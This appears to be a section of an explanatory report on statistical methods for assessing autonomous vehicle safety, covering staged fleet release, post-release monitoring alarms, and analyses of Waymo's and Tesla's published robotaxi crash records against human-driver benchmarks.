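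The new version needs more miles than the old one did, even with 80% confidence in its favour, because θ applies only to the old version. The assessor was 90% confident in advance that the old version met a very strict target, but has no such direct belief about the new one. An assessor who can justify the same θ for the new version should use it. Without any prior belief, the classical test would take 275 million miles, so the old version's record still saves about 100 million. But beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old version increase the number the new one needs, because they make D look more plausible relative to A.

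The method also covers a move to a new city or season. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software. They set θ to 0.8 for both seasons. They set φ to 0.9, partly because adverse scenarios fall from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. After 200 clean summer scenarios, worst-case confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4% without winter evidence. Including 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. The winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 summer ones would, and further winter driving adds little.

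That exchange rate seems reasonable to me, but φ is hard to justify. Fewer adverse scenarios make a season easier only if the policy handles each type as well as before, and summer has its own hazards, such as low sun and more cyclists. For software, a developer could look at its past updates. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of updates don't raise the event rate, it would need about 300 comparable updates, none of which raised it. It would also have to know the event rate after each update, which is hard to measure.

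### Staged release

A company can also ask for permission to drive a limited further distance instead of proving a low rate for the whole life of the car. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this confidence bootstrapping. If a small fleet drives without a mishap (the event of concern, such as a serious accident), that record supports running a somewhat larger fleet or driving for a longer period.

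The calculation reuses the earlier survival formula, with P as the prior probability of no dangerous faults and q as a faulty system's chance of failing on each trip. The chance of T further safe trips after T₀ safe ones is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T₀ + T)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T₀]

The assessor takes the value of q that makes this chance smallest, then finds the largest T for which the chance stays above the required confidence. This T is always a fixed multiple k of T₀. With P at 0.92 and a required confidence of 95%, k is about 5, so after two safe months the assessor can be 95% confident of about ten more with the same number of cars.

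Bishop and colleagues argue that, over a short period, a very low failure rate has almost the same effect as having no faults, which nobody would claim of a learned policy. In their road example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in the next stage. This gives a k of 3. One car drives 10,000 kilometres in the first month without a mishap, which supports three cars in the second. If they also have none, nine cars can drive in the third. After that, the fleet has completed 13 car-months, enough to support another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

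A growing fleet uses up its permitted distance faster. If a company adds cars at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, and the safe period is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. With k at 3, six months of safe driving support six more months, compared with 18 for a fleet of constant size.

Most of this confidence comes from the prior. The 13 car-months cover 130,000 kilometres, which on their own support a bound of only one accident per 43,000 kilometres. The argument also depends on the software and the driving staying the same, so a summer trial doesn't justify a winter one. A single mishap removes all of this confidence. That is sensible early on, when a mishap would be alarming, but a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if its cars are very safe. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for road cars only in the first stages.

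Fleet growth also reveals new problems, and Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects a new batch each time a fleet becomes ten times larger. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, an event that occurs once in 10 million miles would appear about once every 20 years in a fleet of ten cars and five times a year in a fleet of 1,000.

### Who bears the risk of the test

Pedestrians and other drivers take part in a staged release without agreeing to it. Koopman argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that using mishap-free miles to justify more miles exposes them to undue risk, as does releasing updates in phases. He would expand operation as evidence accumulates for each part of the safety argument, instead of relying on the absence of crashes so far. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, compare testing in public to medical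 research. They call for public reporting of adverse events, informed consent and rules for ending the experiment, but not for randomised trials.

Developers reply that delay also leads to deaths. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* describes their view that the number of deaths safer cars could prevent justifies a small risk to unwitting people. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier considers a comparison with drug trials, which are required even though patients die in the meantime. He finds both arguments compelling.

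The developers' reply is strong for a small trial with a firm rule for stopping, but much weaker for a large fleet whose safety is still in doubt. Nine cars driving for 4.3 months cover about 240,000 miles, and even if they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would be expected to cause about 0.03 deaths. At that rate, a thousand cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would cause 24 deaths a year. The reply also depends on the cars turning out to be safer. Koopman accepts in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* that it would be hard to hold back cars 100 times safer than human drivers, but he does not accept this for cars that may be only about as safe, especially if they endanger some vulnerable group more than others.

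Regulators already approve testing in stages. According to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, 30 operators had permission to test in California with a safety driver in June 2025, and six had permission to test without one. Consent is harder to arrange than staged testing, because pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with test vehicles.

### Monitoring after release

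A company can use a control chart to detect a rise in a released fleet's event rate, but only after a delay. It counts events in equal blocks of driving and investigates any unusually high count. Suppose a version normally makes one dangerous decision per 20,000 miles. A block of 200,000 miles contains ten on average, and the company sets the alarm at 20. At the normal rate, a false alarm occurs about once in 290 blocks, or 58 million miles. If an update doubles the rate, just over half of all blocks reach 20, so the alarm takes about 380,000 miles on average. Over that distance, the fleet makes about 38 dangerous decisions instead of 19.

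A sequential alarm can sound before a block ends. The usual one, CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises by 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) with each dangerous decision and falls by 1 for every 20,000 miles, but never below zero. If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 6.6, false alarms are about as rare as on the chart, and a doubling in the rate of dangerous decisions takes about 300,000 miles to detect on average. The 20-car test fleet would take four months to drive that far, while 1,000 taxis driving 100 miles a day each would take three days.

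The same alarm is far too slow for deaths. If the normal rate equals the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, detecting a doubling takes about 1.4 billion miles, during which 30 people die. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would take seven years to cover that distance. Companies therefore have to monitor more frequent events, such as near misses, whose relation to crashes is uncertain and may change with an update.

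Each situation that matters also needs its own alarm. When version 5.3 replaces 5.2 in the example above, the overall rate falls, so a single alarm for the whole fleet doesn't go off even though the rate near schools is ten times higher. An alarm for school miles alone would go off, but only after the fleet had driven enough of them, and they make up only 1% of the total. Outsiders are in a worse position. SFCTA noted in 2025 that California didn't require companies to report the mileage of their commercial service, and a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage.

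A company can detect a change in conditions much sooner than a change in the event rate, because it doesn't have to wait for dangerous decisions. In the fog example, 10,000 miles would normally include about ten in fog, but about 200 after the expansion. The company would know within a day that its certificate assumed the wrong mix of conditions, probably before the fleet had made any dangerous decisions at the new rate of one per 477,000 miles.

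## Read a deployed fleet's record

Waymo and Tesla publish crash figures for their driverless robotaxis. An assessor can apply the Poisson formula to the miles these cars drive, as they would to test miles, and Waymo's cars have driven far more than a test fleet could. But the figures count crashes instead of dangerous decisions. Both companies compare them with human crash rates rather than a fixed limit, so the result also depends on the estimate of human crashes.

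### Waymo's serious-injury crashes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, the latest date its published data cover. It reports a rate of crashes with a serious injury or death 94.8% below a human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, or 55 fewer crashes over that distance. Only a count of three such crashes fits these figures, because human drivers would then have had about 58, and 3 is 94.8% below 58. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages for each city.

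| City | Waymo miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.10 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.39 | 32.5 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0 |

For three events, the exact 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77, which puts Waymo's rate between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles, or 85% to 99% below the benchmark. An assessor who needs only an upper bound can use 7.75, as in the earlier table for test miles, which gives at most one serious-injury crash per 35 million miles. The benchmark would have to be more than seven times too high for the true human rate to be as low as this bound. The absence of such crashes in Atlanta adds almost no evidence, since human drivers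 would have a 15% chance of also having none.

The count could still rise, because Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. One more crash would move the bound from 87% below the benchmark to 84% below.

The reduction has grown with each edition. Fortune (2026) gives Waymo's figure as 90% after 127 million miles, Hawkins (2026) gives 92% after 170 million, and Waymo (2026) gives 94% after 220 million. If the benchmark stayed near 0.21, all three figures are roughly consistent with the same three crashes. That would mean Waymo had none in its last 144 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 30. Either better software or missing police reports could explain this.

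Milder crashes are more common, so errors in the benchmarks matter more than random variation. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any reported injury and 80 in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, both 82% below its benchmarks.

### What the record supports about deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists one death, in a San Francisco collision in January 2025. So there were probably between one and three fatal crashes.

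The best human comparison comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It counted 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in four urban areas where Waymo operates. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

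If Waymo had one fatal crash, the 95% upper bound is 4.74, which is 21% below the human figure of six. If it had two, the bound is 6.30, and the record no longer shows a lower rate of fatal crashes. The human figure may also be too high, because Waymo drives more on slow streets. Almost half of its crashes in the IIHS data happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a comparison with the national death rate.

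Waymo also cites its reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its policy avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that the policy would prevent common fatal crashes. But all of those crashes began with human mistakes, so the simulation can't reveal deaths from mistakes that only a learned policy makes.

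### The Insurance Institute's count

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA under a federal rule, the Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the rule covered many incidents too minor for a human driver to report. Teoh and colleagues merged duplicates among the 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, leaving 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter of these because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. In one removed incident, a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

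That left the 736 crashes mentioned earlier, from all companies. The three researchers read the company's description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually didn't. They accepted any answer that two of them agreed on and discussed the remaining cases. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and included both groups in the results.

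Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. The table compares these 64 with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding motorways.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
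| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The exact interval for Waymo's rate there is 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. The IIHS press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also notes that the Austin sample was small.

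The reporting threshold affects the result far more than chance does. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were clearly reportable, and counting those alone would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the final sample, however minor, would put it 83% above the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against the federal records, which showed signs of police involvement in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes people would report. But these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's driverless crashes follow the same pattern, a count based on police involvement would still put its rate about 59% below the human one. This is a rough check, because police can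 attend a crash without filing a report.

### What goes into a human benchmark

For crashes with any injury, Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% go unreported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those benchmarks slightly too low and the comparison less favorable to its cars.

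Location matters more. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Its benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles. The IIHS figure is 1.27 because it covers a much wider area, including Oakland, and leaves out unreported crashes. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes mostly from location. The IIHS researchers still found 76% fewer injury crashes for Waymo in San Francisco, using their own stricter count of Waymo's crashes.

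Both comparisons leave out motorways, where people have fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. Neither adjusts for the time of day, because mileage data for human drivers aren't detailed enough. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than people do, the human crash rate used as the benchmark is too low for a fair comparison.

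A comparison with human drivers can also mislead if it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, while a robotaxi company counts every crash that any of its cars is in. Waymo calculates that Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares Tesla's crashes with a human average of one per 500,000 miles, which is close to the lower rate. Counting crashed vehicles instead gives one per 300,000 miles and reduces the apparent gap from about ninefold to fivefold, before any correction for unreported crashes.

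Robotaxis are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety equipment. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the car explains little of the difference.

In simulation, Waymo compares its policy with an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. It can't turn this standard into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. To match Waymo's upper bound for serious injuries, sober, attentive drivers would need less than about a seventh of the average crash rate, which seems unlikely. But Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than human drivers doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe.

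### Tesla's zero

Tesla's October 2026 robotaxi report covers 3.1 million miles (about 5 million kilometres) driven from 22 January to 18 October with no safety employee in the car. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla reports no injury crashes and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1. With no crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 3.0. If the benchmark and the reporting are sound, the record therefore rules out an injury crash rate above about a third of the human rate.

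The report's other counts of zero support weaker claims. On average, human drivers would have had 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment, so the upper bound on the fleet's rate is 73% of theirs. They would have hit an average of 0.52 pedestrians or cyclists, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 59% chance of hitting none.

Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. An occupant of the SUV went to hospital. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault. If Tesla did the same, it would have one injury crash, and the bound would rise to 52% of the benchmark.

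The benchmark has to follow the same rule. In a collision between two vehicles, usually only one makes the first contact. If the 9.1 figure covers every injury crash a human driver would be in, the matching figure might be about half that. The bound after no events would be two-thirds of the human rate instead of one-third.

Federal records show that a fleet can have crashes without injuries. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 crash reports from Tesla's robotaxi service, with a median speed of 1 mph before the crash. The reports include rides with a safety monitor (an employee on board who can stop the car), but Tesla's total of 3.1 million miles excludes those rides, so an assessor can't divide the 43 reports by that distance to get a crash rate.

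Federal records can also change after publication. According to EVXL, Tesla updated its report of a July 2025 crash five months later to add an injury and a hospital visit. The robotaxi report came out three days after the period it covers, so similar updates may still follow. Tesla had at first redacted its descriptions of these crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that Tesla later released all 17 descriptions it had filed, and that the automated system wasn't to blame for most of the crashes.

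Human supervisors complicate the record further. In Austin, Tesla started with monitors in its cars, and Electrek points out that nobody outside the company knows how often they prevented a crash. Excluding those miles was the right choice for a driverless record. But remote operators can still assist or control the cars, and Tesla includes crashes that happened while they were doing so. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter post, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal reports. If an operator prevents a crash, the record still counts those miles as crash-free, though the operator deserves part of the credit.

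Most of Tesla's evidence is also recent. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) gives the total in late July, so Tesla drove almost 90% of the miles in under three months. Only 113,000 miles were in rain. At Tesla's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance, so the record contains almost no evidence about safety on wet roads.

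### Critics and the RAVE checklist

Fortune's discussion of Waymo's figures quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who objects that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Comparing like trips would mean matching the street, hour, weather and type of driver. Waymo can match the area, but accepts that no perfect comparison exists. It would also like to compare itself with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but says no suitable public data exist for them.

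Other experts told NBC Bay Area in 2024 that it might be too early for firm conclusions. Waymo had driven 22 million miles by then, and at today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had fewer than five serious-injury crashes over that distance. The objection was strong at the time, but it has weakened as Waymo has driven more miles, except for conclusions about deaths.

In 2025, fifteen researchers, including staff of Waymo and IIHS, published the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) to answer objections about unfair comparisons. It recommends matching crash definitions and driving conditions as closely as the data allow, and dealing explicitly with crashes that people don't report. IIHS researchers cite it in support of including the possibly reportable crashes, a choice that made Waymo look worse.

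The checklist also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. In its example, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Another objection is that a crash has fewer people to injure when the Waymo car is empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty. No one was hurt in 25 of those 31 crashes, compared with 18 of the 33 with people in the car. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also 82% below the benchmark. This is a good reason to doubt that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injuries, though they probably explain some of it.

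Critics can also object that Waymo measures its own safety. Outsiders can check its crash counts because it publishes the federal report numbers, and the IIHS study is a partly independent test. But both studies use mileage that Waymo supplied. Federal rules don't require companies to report miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed and had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation. A checklist can't solve this problem. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage reports for each location.

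### Bad decisions that hit nothing

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause a patient's death without crashing. In 2024, NBC Bay Area reported accusations that Waymo's cars had blocked emergency crews and nearly hit school crossing guards. The federal reporting rule covers crashes, so such events usually don't appear in its data.

School buses are a similar case. According to Humanoid Liability, federal investigators asked Waymo why a software update in November 2025 hadn't fixed its cars' behaviour around them, and Waymo recalled the software. Suppose a fleet illegally passes one stopped bus in 100, and a child is crossing in front of the bus on one of every 1,000 such passes. After 100,000 encounters, the fleet has broken the law 1,000 times but put a child directly in its path about once, and it may still have no crashes on record.

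NHTSA is also examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove too fast near schools, without any contact or injury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Even some crashes are missing from the comparisons. If a robotaxi swerves and causes two other cars to collide, Waymo leaves the crash out unless its own car made contact, to match police data, which also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

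To count such decisions, an assessor has to review ordinary driving under a written rule, as in a road test. Complaints can't replace this review, because their number depends on whether anyone happened to see or film the car. A company could help by publishing how often its cars met a stopped school bus or an ambulance and how often they responded correctly.

### The policy and the service around it

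A fleet's record covers the whole service, including parts outside the policy and its checking layer. Waymo's cars can signal remote staff for help in confusing situations, and the company chooses where they operate. A low crash rate shows that this combination works on those streets, but it doesn't show how the policy would perform without the remote staff.

Crash totals also include other drivers' mistakes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. The car was standing still in 28 of the 64. Ten crashes give a 95% upper bound of 17.0 expected crashes, or at most one per 2.9 million miles. This is closer to a bound on the policy's harmful mistakes, but it relies on descriptions that the companies wrote and often partly redacted. It also can't be compared with a human rate, because the researchers didn't judge who contributed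 most to human drivers' crashes.

Crash types can reveal specific faults. A policy that often braked for no reason should get hit from behind more often than human drivers do. In the IIHS data, Waymo cars were hit from behind 40% less often, although the 95% interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Waymo's larger record has 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. Neither result suggests frequent unnecessary braking, though the 48% figure also includes crashes in which the Waymo car hit the one in front.

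Turning crashes into a rate of dangerous decisions requires assuming what fraction of those decisions lead to a serious injury, which the crash record can't show. The earlier illustration used one in 1,000. If that were true of Waymo and its own decisions had caused all three serious crashes, they would correspond to about 3,000 dangerous decisions, or one per 90,000 miles. If the fraction were one in 100, they would correspond to about 300.

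The pooled record also contains little driving by Waymo's current software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that Waymo installed its fix for motorway construction zones between 16 and 29 June, so the corrected software drove at most the last two weeks of the 271.3 million miles, or about 8 million miles at the fleet's recent pace. Human drivers would have had 1.7 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so few that even a record with none would not show an improvement. They would have had about 30 crashes with any injury, which is enough to check whether the new version's injury-crash rate is still far below the human benchmark.
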